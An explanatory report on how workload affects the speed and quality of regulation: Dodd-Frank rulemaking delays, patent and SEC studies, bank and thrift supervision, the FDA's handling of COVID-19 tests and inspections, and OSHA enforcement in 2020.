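During the oil shocks, Congress gave most of the emergency work to one new agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, it divided the work among agencies that mostly already existed. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 21 July 2010, required 398 rules on matters from mortgage lending to executive pay. The law firm Davis Polk, which kept a running count of the rules the agencies had finished, found that 280 of the 398 had a specified deadline (quoted in beSpacific, *Davis Polk*, 2013).

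### Rules that fell due together

Congress set many of the Dodd-Frank Act's rulemaking deadlines close together. At the end of April 2011, only 5.4 percent of the required rules were final, according to PYMNTS's *Just 5% of Dodd-Frank Rules Finished; More Agencies Likely to Miss Deadlines*, and the law firm Davis Polk warned that many agencies would have "no choice but to miss deadlines". The firm projected that agencies would have missed 131 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) reports that 105 of those fell within three weeks.

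The later counts come from The Hill's *Regulators missing a slew of Dodd-Frank deadlines* for the end of 2011, and from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its *Three-Year* (2013) and *Four-Year* (2014) editions.

| | Deadlines passed | Rules overdue | Share overdue | Required rules finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 149 | 74.5% | 86 of 400 |
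| July 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% | 123 of 398 |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% | 158 of 398 |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% | 208 of 398 |

The last row understates how many deadlines the agencies missed. Davis Polk counted a rule as missed only while it was overdue, so a rule finished two years late moved into the "met" column. Since 172 rules were already overdue in July 2013, agencies missed at least 61 percent of the 280 deadlines. The improvement over the following year came from finishing overdue rules, because only one more deadline passed. At the average pace of the first four years, 52 rules a year, agencies would have needed until 2018 to finish the remaining 190.

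The Dodd-Frank deadlines were Congress's guesses about how long each rule would take, so missing one does not show that the rule was impossible. Katz (2013), in *Dodd-Frank*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, nonetheless took the backlog as evidence that the law was unworkable. The differences between agencies are more informative. In 2014, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had finished 50 of its 60 rules, the banking regulators 70 of 135, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 42 of 95.

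The CFTC was by far the smaller of the two commissions. It already regulated futures, and the act also gave it most of the swaps market, which was about eight times the size of the futures market. In a swap, two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. The CFTC's budget was about $169 million in 2010 and $205 million in 2012, when it had requested $308 million, and its staff stayed at around 700. The SEC, which oversees the stock and bond markets, had about 4,000 staff and a budget that rose from $1.1 billion in 2010 to $1.35 billion in 2014.

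Staff numbers therefore cannot explain which agency finished first. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, made the swaps rules his priority, and most of them concerned one market, so work on one rule helped with the next. Because the commission moved so quickly, firms could not comply with some of the rules in time. Its staff issued scores of "no-action letters" promising not to enforce particular provisions against them, so they ended up doing much of the work later, by granting exceptions.

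Rules that several agencies had to write together were especially slow, because they had to get through each agency's queue. Five agencies had to agree on the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit. It was due in October 2011, and they adopted it in December 2013. Six agencies had to write a rule on bonuses that encourage excessive risk. They proposed versions in 2011 and 2016 but had still not finished a decade after the deadline.

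Court rulings added to the regulators' work. In July 2011, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have let large shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. The court held that the SEC had not properly weighed the rule's costs. The ruling raised the standard of economic analysis for every financial rule still in draft. In September 2012, a district court threw out the CFTC's limits on commodity speculation because the agency had not first found them necessary. The CFTC adopted replacements in 2020.

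No one has separated the effects of staffing, joint rulemaking and lawsuits on the delay. The counts also don't measure the ordinary work that agencies neglected while writing the rules, or any loss of quality in the rules themselves. Economists and accounting researchers have studied both kinds of harm at agencies whose workload changed for other reasons.

### Half the time for each decision

The best measurements of hurried decisions come from the US Patent Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, and spend about 19 hours on an average application. The office sets the hours by field and pay grade, and allows less time after each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

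Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as an experiment. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners, and compared the same examiner at different grades. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a small group, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions.

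Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after every promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, and the average rate was 68 percent. Controlling for years of experience reduces the difference to 10.3 points. Examiners who stayed in a grade long enough became stricter, then became more lenient when the next promotion cut the time they had for each application.

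They also did less of the slow work of proving that an invention is obvious, which means piecing together several earlier documents. The share of rejections on that ground fell by 5 percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. To test the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners spend more on each case. Both foreign offices allowed 44 percent of them. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be allowed by both than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

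Supervisors also check senior examiners less closely, which might make those examiners careless. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose after the early promotions, when the formal checks did not change, and that carelessness would not lead examiners to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. The argument is persuasive, though informal checking may have loosened before the formal checks did. The estimates also rely most on examiners who spent some years in each grade.

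Researchers calculate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as those at pay grade GS-7. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, reports the same researchers' later estimate that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal expenses.

If an overloaded patent office halved the time it spent on each application, it would decide twice as many, and its backlog figures would improve. The harm would appear years later, in lawsuits over patents it should have refused.

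### What a busy office leaves out

Other agencies keep up by taking fewer cases. At the SEC, staff read companies' filings and send comment letters asking for corrections or explanations. More than 70 percent of these companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive together.

*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) found that SEC staff sent fewer letters in busy periods and took longer to send them. The staff triaged well, concentrating on the worst disclosure problems, and the researchers found no evidence that they missed serious problems more often.

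The result was worse when the extra work was unexpected. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, studied waves of share offerings and acquisitions, whose documents the same staff must review at short notice. During unusually large waves, the staff's letters about annual and quarterly reports were of lower quality, and investors reacted less to the companies' earnings announcements in the following quarter. The two studies measure quality differently, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that staff can plan for a rush in March but not for a merger boom.

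A small new duty may also displace ordinary work. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) found that SEC letters asking companies about dealings with countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism were less likely to raise accounting questions, and that the staff were more likely to miss an error in the accounts.

Choosing well is harder in the SEC's enforcement division, where one case can last for years. Samuel Bonsall, Eric Holzman and Brian Miller describe their study of the division in *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The SEC keeps investigations secret, but a new dataset gave the opening and closing dates of those it had closed since 2000. The researchers used these dates to count the open cases at each regional office. They then looked at companies that had to correct their published accounts, which often prompts an investigation.

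When an office's backlog rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary change, the office was 10.4 percent less likely to investigate a company with faulty accounts. When it did investigate, it was 19.4 percent less likely to bring an enforcement action. If both effects hold together, the chance that such a company faces enforcement falls by roughly 28 percent. Investigations also took longer, and penalties were smaller.

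Busy SEC offices still pursued two of the commission's declared priorities, misstated revenue and heavy insider selling, but neglected a third, the cases in which shareholders had lost most. Those cases take longest, so an office short of time has a reason to avoid them. Busy offices were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. Private lawsuits did not make up for the missing investigations, because an SEC action makes a class action more likely.

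There is modest evidence that the companies that escaped investigation later had poorer accounts and lower share returns. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the patent promotions provide, because backlogs are not assigned at random and offices that take on fewer cases may also differ in other ways.

### When supervision nearly stops

A regulator also influences firms it never formally punishes, because they know they are being watched. An office move showed how much this matters. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice, for better air connections.

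Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 staff in the supervision division, including its chief, resigned rather than move. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts, and supervision did not recover for about two years.

Because the rules stayed the same, this is an unusually clean test of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those elsewhere, from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. They measured the share of assets in commercial property, land development and similar ventures. Congress had recently opened these ventures to thrifts, and most thrift managers knew little about them.

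- The unsupervised thrifts increased that share by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the others on average, and by over 7 points by the end of 1985.
- Their assets grew 15 to 21 percent faster.
- Their reported capital, the cushion against losses, rose slightly. But they had padded it with accounting devices, and their core capital fell by about 1 percent of assets.

The researchers found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with Missouri. Neither state produced much oil, so oil prices seem unlikely to explain the pattern, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Commercial banks in the five states had different supervisors and showed no such change.

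Early in 1986 the other eleven regions lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. They carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district had managed in 1985, and the additional risk-taking stopped. They knew nothing about the individual thrifts, which suggests that borrowed staff who know the trade can do some good immediately. But they could not undo the loans already made. By a rough calculation, the gap in supervision caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

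### Dividing the hours between banks

The Federal Reserve's supervisors faced a larger version of the problem in 2008, when many banks were in trouble at once. Comparing closely watched banks with others would be misleading, because supervisors spend most time on banks they already worry about. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, had records of supervisors' working hours from 1998 to 2014 at about 770 bank holding companies with assets of at least $1 billion. They looked for reasons why a bank might get more or less attention that had nothing to do with its own risk:

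1. Other banks in its district needed more work, which left less time for it.
2. It was one of the largest banks in its district, and so got more attention than a bank of the same size that was not among the largest in its own district.
3. It was a smaller, healthy bank, which supervisors had to examine only every other year.

They estimate that doubling the supervisory hours at a bank cuts its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Severe stress means failure or one of the two worst ratings. For the riskiest banks, the reduction is about 8 points.

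The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half after the crisis, but its workload grew faster. Institutions such as Goldman Sachs came under its supervision, and by 2010 almost a third of banks had unsatisfactory ratings. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the value to supervisors of one more hour of work rose by more than 50 percent by 2009 and returned to its 2006 level only in 2014. If the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its aftermath.

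Supervisors responded by giving priority to the largest banks. Other things equal, supervisory hours at banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by about 90 percent after 2008, and hours at smaller banks fell by about 20 percent. Eisenbach (2016) had earlier described supervisors making the same choice in periods of distress, when they took hours from small banks but not from large ones. The change reduced risk at large banks but increased it by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. It may still have been the right choice, since the failure of one giant bank can bring down others and the estimates exclude that damage.

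Moving staff hours between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts would have helped much less than hiring earlier. When the researchers modelled a single national pool in place of twelve separate staffs, distress fell only slightly on average, although a few districts benefited greatly.

They also estimate that one percent more supervision would cost the Federal Reserve $16 million a year, or $47 million if two other banking agencies expanded too, and would save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The savings estimate is probably too high because it applies one average effect to all $19 trillion of bank assets. The largest banks hold most of those assets, but much of the evidence on outright failures comes from the examination schedule of smaller banks.

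### From one busy office to a whole economy

These studies, which cover several agencies and use several methods, establish that workload affects the quality of regulation as well as its speed. It is less clear how large the effect would be if every agency became overloaded in the same year.

Most of the studies are designed to exclude the disruption of many sectors at once. To isolate the effect of workload, Frakes and Wasserman and Kandrac and Schlusche remove the effects of anything that changed across the whole country in a given year. They compare hurried examiners or understaffed districts with the rest, and an economy-wide shock would leave no unaffected group for comparison. The bank-hours study does cover a national crisis, but only in one industry, and its estimate of the effect of earlier hiring comes from a model.

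The harm in these studies may also have been smaller because of their settings. The SEC's busy season comes every year and ends after a few months, so experienced staff know what to put aside. The five states without supervisors recovered with help from eleven regions that still had them, but in a shock with a common cause, all twelve regions would have been short of supervisors. Patent examiners and bank supervisors were also doing familiar work faster, whereas a new technology brings cases that nobody has learned to judge. A backlog several times larger than usual might do disproportionate damage, and none of these studies covers one.

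Other differences point the opposite way. The patent examiners and the SEC's regional offices had to work with the procedures they were given, whereas leaders in a crisis can ask for money, drop minor duties, or replace thousands of rulings with a class decision. The Federal Reserve got its extra staff, but too late for the worst years.

Haste will not push every regulator towards leniency. A patent examiner must grant an application unless he can justify refusing it, so lack of time favours the applicant. Similarly, an SEC investigator who never opens a case leaves the company alone. But nobody may sell a new drug until the medicines regulator approves it, so if its staff do nothing, patients who might have taken the drug go without it.

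## COVID-19 at the US medical regulator, 2020 to 2023

In the first half of 2020, the FDA had to decide on COVID-19 tests, masks, ventilators and drugs almost at the same time, and the first vaccines followed later that year. Its Center for Devices and Radiological Health handled tests, masks and ventilators, while separate centres handled drugs and vaccines.

The device centre received by far the most requests. *A Year Into the Pandemic*, by two of the centre's leaders, Shuren and Maisel, reports over 17,000 ordinary filings in 2020 and more than 5,500 emergency ones, an overall increase of 38 percent. *FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health's Continued Efforts*, by the same two, puts the emergency filings at over 8,000 by mid-2022, including "pre-emergency" requests, in which a company asks for advice on its data before it formally applies.

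### A lower standard of evidence

Since 2004 the FDA has been able to grant an emergency use authorisation, which is temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product. The secretary of health and human services, whose department includes the FDA, must first declare that an emergency justifies it. The secretary did this for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020. A product then has to meet four conditions:

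1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second condition is the main difference from ordinary approval, which requires reasonable assurance that a product is safe and effective. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a manufacturer seeking full approval for a test submits about 2,000 pages, while an emergency request is between 100 and 200 pages.

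The emergency standard leaves the FDA a lot of room to decide how much evidence is enough. In March 2020, on thin evidence, it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June when better trials suggested the drug did not work. It asked for much more evidence for vaccines, announcing in June 2020 that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent more effective than a placebo in a large trial.

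### The first test fails

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, usually designs the first American test for a new disease because it gets samples of the pathogen before anyone else. The FDA authorised the CDC's COVID-19 test on 4 February, a day after receiving the full application. HHS OIG's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's inspector general, records that ten public health laboratories had reported by 10 February that one component did not work, and 26 had done so by 12 February.

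The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing successfully until it learned from CDC on 21 February that only seven public health laboratories were using CDC's test. The FDA sent an official to CDC, who concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination during manufacture had caused the fault. On 26 February the FDA told laboratories they could leave out the faulty component. It did not authorise any other test until 29 February.

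Some laboratory associations blame the authorisation rule for part of the delay. In normal times the FDA did not review most tests that a hospital laboratory designed and ran, but during the emergency it required laboratories to get authorisation first. The emergency therefore made it harder for capable laboratories to start testing, and many did not know they could apply. The FDA replies that no developer except CDC sent it data from clinical samples before the end of February.

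Both accounts are probably right. Samples were scarce, and of the 226 developers who told HHS OIG they had looked for material to check their tests, 173 had trouble getting it. A more lenient rule would not have helped them, but it might have helped a few hospital laboratories that had their own samples, at a time when even a few more laboratories would have mattered. The FDA's ignorance of what was happening in laboratories is harder to defend. It dealt with test developers rather than the people who ran the tests, and it learned of the shortfall partly from the press.

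### Templates

In January 2020 the FDA began sending developers templates that listed the studies an application needed. The templates saved time for developers and for reviewers, who based their internal memos on them. The FDA cut the template for molecular tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, from 30 pages to nine.

The FDA also accepted weaker evidence while patient samples were scarce. Developers could use "contrived" samples, made by adding material such as inactivated virus to ordinary human specimens, and the agency authorised 59 tests on that basis. From May it recommended real patient samples again.

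Frequent changes to the FDA's requirements created work for developers. By the end of May the agency had revised one template six times. A developer who had followed an old version might learn only when a reviewer opened its file that it had to repeat its experiments. In HHS OIG's survey, 65 percent of developers said keeping up with the changing requirements was challenging to some degree. That figure covers only the 237 developers who replied, so it may overstate or understate the problem.

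### Selling tests before review

On 29 February the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could use their own diagnostic tests before it had reviewed them. A laboratory had to check that its test worked, notify the FDA and apply for authorisation within 15 business days. On 16 March the FDA extended this to commercial manufacturers and let states take over authorising their own laboratories. It also allowed antibody tests, which detect past infection, without an application.

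Under these policies, a slow review let a test stay on the market unreviewed, whereas before it had kept the test off. Slow hearings had similarly let gas producers charge new prices in the 1950s. Those producers could refund overcharges, but laboratories had no comparable way to undo a wrong diagnosis.

The policy for laboratories increased testing quickly. Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week, 65 had done so by late March and 245 by 11 May. Representatives of test developers told GAO that the policy had been instrumental in raising capacity. But quality was poor. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82. The laboratories corrected many of these faults and the FDA ultimately refused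 only several of the 82, so the figure does not show that two thirds of the tests gave wrong results. Nobody knows how many patients received wrong results in the meantime.

Most commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests preferred to wait for authorisation. Authorisation gave them legal protection against some claims, and one developer said that insurers would not pay for its test without it.

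Antibody tests turned out much worse. The FDA had expected researchers to use them and wanted to reserve its reviewers for diagnostic tests. By the end of April manufacturers had put 164 on the market, some falsely advertised as FDA-approved or able to diagnose COVID-19. On 4 May, when only 12 antibody tests had passed review, the FDA told manufacturers to apply for review within ten business days. It eventually removed more than 260 from its list of permitted tests, and its officials later called the March policy "flawed".

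### Sorting the queue

At first, the FDA reviewed every test it received. One official said this was necessary because the country had no national testing strategy. The agency's microbiology reviewers, who normally handled about 100 test applications a year, were getting more than 100 a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision. Many developers had never dealt with the FDA, and they were less likely to get a test authorised. Among developers surveyed, 20 of the 22 who had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary approval got their first COVID-19 test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience.

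The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton assessed the response for the FDA in the *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*. The review times it reports show where much of the effort went.

| Month of application | Test filings received | Median days to authorise | Median days to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 371 | 14 | 152 |
| April 2020 | 554 | 29 | 186 |
| July 2020 | 329 | 70 | 168 |
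| September 2020 | 283 | 92 | 81 |
| November 2020 | 148 | 99 | 61 |
| January 2021 | 151 | 36 | 36 |

(The filings include requests for advice and for changes to authorised tests. The review times cover only original applications that the FDA had decided by 12 April 2021, so the later figures are probably too low.)

In the spring of 2020, the FDA took about five months longer to refuse a bad test than to authorise a good one. A formal refusal went through many layers of review, up to the agency's chief scientist, and reviewers often spent weeks helping developers repair their applications. The weakest applications therefore took up a lot of time that reviewers could have spent on stronger ones.

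The device centre changed this in stages:

- In May 2020 it began giving priority to tests that people could use at home or in a clinic, and to those that could process thousands of samples a day.
- In October it made it easier to turn down applications with serious faults, and to close low-priority ones without reviewing them. It closed more than 200 from laboratories, because the health department had decided in August that the FDA could no longer require review of their tests.
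- On 30 November it introduced a check on every incoming file. About two fifths of the applications that went through this check, 144 of 357, lacked basic information.
- On the same day it set up two review tracks. The aim was a recommendation within 30 days for tests that met a critical need, and within 60 days for the rest.

The centre did not publish its priorities until October 2020, five months after it began using them. It had mentioned them in weekly public calls, but a fifth of the developers in the survey never joined one. Some developers waited five months or more to learn that the FDA would not review their test.

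Review times fell after these changes. But the FDA was also getting fewer applications and had more reviewers by then, so the improvement wasn't all due to triage. It also didn't last, and by December 2021 reviews averaged 65 days, according to GAO.

Class decisions had mixed results. In March 2020 the FDA issued an "umbrella" authorisation and could add any laboratory's molecular test that met its conditions. It covered 38 tests, about 14 percent of the molecular tests authorised by May 2021. A second umbrella, for antibody tests, covered none. The FDA withdrew it after three months because its conditions were too narrow, and went back to deciding on each test separately.

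### Borrowed and hired reviewers

The number of staff reviewing COVID-19 tests rose from 60 in March 2020 to 180 a year later. Almost all of the microbiology division moved to COVID-19 work that month, leaving two people for everything else. Other staff came from elsewhere in the FDA, and one-time funding from Congress paid for temporary employees, contractors and outside reviewers.

Test reviewers are specialists, and every other kind of help depended on the limited time of those the FDA already had. They had to train the newcomers, which took time away from their own files. The extra staff also came late. Filings peaked at 554 in April 2020 and had fallen to 196 a month by the time the team reached 180 people.

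### Why officials turned against the policy

By 30 September 2021 the FDA had authorised 412 tests. It also listed another 370 that it allowed without having reviewed them. Laboratories had developed 285 of these and manufacturers the other 85. The FDA did not know how many were in use. GAO checked the websites for 25 of the manufacturers' tests and found that at least five seemed to be for sale.

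Officials told GAO that they began to worry in the spring of 2020, and that by the autumn they thought the risks of allowing unreviewed tests were starting to outweigh the benefits. Their reasoning was sound. In March 2020 an extra test of doubtful quality might be the only one a hospital could get, but by the autumn nearly 300 tests had authorisation, so an unreviewed one added much less. The risk had not shrunk, because staff gave each new application only a quick check, which could not show whether the test was accurate. Serious faults often came to light only in a full review, and many tests waited a long time for one. In November 2021, 65 percent of the manufacturers' diagnostic tests on the lists had been there for at least a year.

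Sources differ on how much priority these tests received. HHS OIG reports that the FDA moved them up the queue from May 2020. According to the FDA assessment, reviewers put them behind tests not yet in use, unless a first look raised concerns about safety or performance. The long waits fit the second account better. Reviewing new tests first was a reasonable way to increase supply, but it meant that tests already in use that nobody had checked were reviewed last.

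The FDA could not rely on complaints to find faulty tests that it had not reviewed. It received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests by the end of 2021, but by that September it had linked only five to unreviewed tests. Officials thought this might be because few people used those tests. GAO suggested their developers may not have known they had to report problems, because the FDA had not clearly told them.

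The FDA began to end the policy only on 15 November 2021, a year after officials began to doubt it. The health department's decision of August 2020 probably explains much of the delay, because it kept the FDA from requiring review of laboratories' tests, which were three quarters of the total. The department withdrew that decision on the day the FDA changed its policy. But no similar decision kept the FDA from requiring review of the 85 tests made by manufacturers. In the autumn of 2021 the FDA was deciding on about 23 COVID-19 test applications a week, so reviewing all 370 tests would have taken about 16 weeks even if no other applications had arrived.

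The FDA chose a quicker method. It gave developers who had applied before February 2021 a 45-day deadline to confirm that they still wanted a review, and those who did not reply had to withdraw their tests. By April 2022, only 68 tests were left on the lists.

GAO mainly criticized the FDA for never saying under what conditions it would stop allowing unreviewed tests. The FDA had good reasons to adopt the policy in an emergency, but without such conditions it had nothing to prompt a review when supplies improved.

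### Ordinary devices that waited

The rush displaced work on other devices, especially tests for other diseases. In 2020 the device centre began refusing most pre-submission meetings on these tests. Companies use pre-submissions to ask, before spending money on a study, what evidence the FDA will want. The centre made exceptions for COVID-19, for tests that help doctors choose a drug, for devices with "breakthrough" status and for anything else of major importance to public health. It reopened these meetings to everyone on 1 June 2022.

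Formal applications for other tests also waited longer, and some went unread for weeks. The divisions that dealt with masks, ventilators and hospital equipment took 120 days to give pre-submission advice instead of the usual 70, but still met their deadlines for most applications to sell a product. Reviews of most other devices, including AI software that reads medical scans, stayed close to normal.

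The centre had therefore chosen to keep making decisions and stop giving advice. This was sensible, because a company with a finished product loses more from a delay. But a company that never gets advice may run the wrong study or abandon its product, and the FDA's statistics on review times don't include either outcome.

### Factories that nobody visited

The FDA also inspects factories that make food, drugs and devices. In March 2020 it stopped all but the most urgent inspections, mainly because of the danger to staff and the difficulty of travel. The halted inspections were therefore not displaced work in the usual sense.

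Inspections of foreign drug factories fell the most. These factories make up close to 60 percent of those supplying the American market, and GAO notes that the FDA's inspections of them had only begun to rise in 2019, after several years of decline. Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program* reports that the FDA carried out three foreign inspections from March to 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. It carried out 52 domestic inspections, down from about 400, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers*. Over the whole fiscal year, it carried out 56 percent fewer drug inspections than in each of the two previous years.

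By March 2021 the FDA had postponed more than 15,000 routine domestic inspections. Most of the outstanding inspections were food inspections. The agency returned to normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and aimed to complete 14 percent of the 15,514 then outstanding by the end of September. Citeline's *Resiliency Roadmap Update* reports that it completed 31 percent, which left more than two thirds still to do.

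Inspections of drug factories took longer to recover. They had largely resumed by March 2022, two years after the pause, but in fiscal year 2023 the FDA carried out only 621 abroad and 444 in the US, 36 percent below the pre-pandemic level. By then the main obstacle was the loss of investigators rather than the virus, and GAO urged the agency to address the reasons they were leaving.

The FDA found substitutes for some inspections. In *Next Steps*, her testimony to a Senate committee as the agency's acting head, Woodcock (2021) said that staff had requested records from makers of drugs and biological products more than 1,300 times and had watched factories by live video. She reported that the lack of inspections had delayed only 68 of more than 13,500 applications for approval or authorisation. That figure covers products waiting to enter the market, so it does not show whether factories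 already supplying it became careless, which routine inspections are meant to prevent.

### Why the vaccines were faster

The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine 21 days after they applied on 20 November 2020. Moderna's vaccine took 18 days and Johnson & Johnson's took 23. For COVID-19 tests submitted that November and later authorised, the median wait was 99 days. The vaccine decisions were faster even though each application relied on a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, and independent advisers discussed it in public before the FDA decided.

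One reason is that there were only three vaccines to review, whereas the device centre received 3,672 filings about COVID-19 tests between February 2020 and March 2021. The cost of a large trial kept the number of vaccines down, while a laboratory could design a test in weeks. The vaccine centre also had its own staff, so it did not have to wait behind the tests. With so few applications, it could assign doctors, statisticians and manufacturing experts to one file at the same time, whereas one reviewer of tests reported having 28 files.

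The FDA also did much of the work before the applications arrived. According to Woodcock, its staff were in intensive contact with the manufacturers throughout the trials, which shortened the gaps between phases. The 21 days therefore cover only the last stage of a review that had been under way for months. This early contact resembles the pre-submission advice that the device centre had stopped giving to makers of most other tests. Companies also built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, with the government carrying much of the financial risk.

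Vaccine makers also had a clear and fairly stable target. The FDA published its 50 percent efficacy threshold in June 2020, before the large trials began, whereas test developers had to follow templates that changed every few weeks.

Treatments were an intermediate case. A special programme for them drew reviewers from elsewhere in the agency. By the end of September 2021, companies were planning more than 660 drug development programmes, and the FDA had reviewed over 470 trials, approved one drug and authorised eleven treatments.

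FDA officials later concluded that in the next outbreak the government should authorise a few well-designed tests and have contract manufacturers make them in bulk. Once outside firms were making CDC's own test, over a million went out in the first week of March 2020 and over ten million in the third, which gives the idea some support. But relying on one test had caused the crisis in February, and when chemicals and swabs ran short, hospitals needed tests that used different ones. A few designs that a government laboratory had checked in advance would probably have been safer than one test or several hundred.

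### What the FDA kept after 2023

The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the emergency authorisations stayed in force because they depend on a separate declaration. The FDA had published a plan for moving devices to ordinary approval, so that hospitals would not lose them all on one day.

Some pandemic arrangements have continued. In 2022 the FDA, CDC and several laboratory associations signed an agreement on how to communicate in emergencies, and they used it during the mpox outbreak that year. In December 2022 Congress extended to device makers the FDA's power to demand records before or instead of an inspection. The agency also accepted the main recommendations of the Booz Allen assessment. It promised better software for tracking applications, a plan for moving staff in an emergency, a pool of qualified contractors and ready-made templates for likely diseases. These are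 forms of surge capacity, though most were still plans when the agency described them.

The rules on unreviewed tests remain less settled. In May 2024 the FDA published draft guidance on when it would allow such tests in a future emergency, with periodic reviews of any policy it adopted. In February 2025 GAO still listed its recommendation as partly addressed. The FDA also issued a rule in 2024 to bring laboratories' own tests under regular review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. The FDA's authority over those tests, which caused confusion in February and August 2020, therefore remains in doubt.

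## COVID-19 in workplaces, benefit systems and state governments, 2020 to 2023

The FDA had to judge hundreds of products at once, but the epidemic also overwhelmed agencies that did not regulate medicines. In March 2020, workplace inspectors, unemployment offices, small-business lenders and hospital regulators all needed more staff, better computers or new legal powers within the same few weeks, and few had anything to spare for the others.

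### More complaints, half the inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces federal safety rules for 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites. It was already short of inspectors, with 748 in 2020, down from 1,059 in 2011. Another 1,023 inspectors worked for states that run their own programmes under OSHA's supervision. Counting both groups, there was about one inspector for every 4,500 worksites.

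The Labor Department inspector general's audit *Increased Worksite Complaints and Reduced OSHA Inspections* (2021) compared February to October 2020 with the same months of 2019. Complaints rose 15 percent, to 23,447, and inspections fell by half, to 13,010. OSHA had suspended most routine visits to protect its staff and did much of the remaining work by telephone, video and email. OSHA could probably have handled the extra complaints if its inspectors had still been visiting workplaces.

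OSHA received 11,041 complaints and referrals about COVID-19, and 451 of them, or 4 percent, led to an inspection. It opened another 682 inspections after deaths. OSHA often handles less serious complaints by contacting the employer and asking for a written reply, so the 4 percent figure makes its response look weaker than it was. But letters lack the immediate effect of a visit. An earlier audit found that in about a third of citations, the employer fixed the hazard during the inspection or within a day of it.

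Inspectors also had no rule written for an airborne virus. OSHA had issued 33 guidance documents by late October 2020, but employers did not have to follow them. Inspectors could enforce older standards, such as those on respirators, or the "general duty clause", which requires employers to remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm workers. Using that clause takes a lot of evidence, and OSHA cited only three employers under it for COVID-19 in those nine months.

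States with their own programmes found 1,679 violations, compared with OSHA's 295. Four of these states wrote emergency COVID-19 standards, but the standards cannot explain most of the gap. California, Michigan and Washington accounted for 1,198 of the violations. Michigan issued its standard less than two weeks before the count ended, California issued its standard a month after the count ended, and Washington was not among the four. The number of inspections and officials' willingness to issue citations probably mattered more.

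OSHA also missed a chance to get help from other agencies. The Agriculture Department had inspectors inside meat plants, and other federal agencies had staff overseeing nursing homes and prisons. They could have told OSHA when workers had no masks or stood shoulder to shoulder. DOL OIG found in 2022 that OSHA had no up-to-date agreements for this and did not track which agencies sent it referrals. The other agencies' staff were not trained to spot workplace hazards, and their managers did not want to add to their workload. Still, even a busy agency can make a short telephone call to report a crowded production line.

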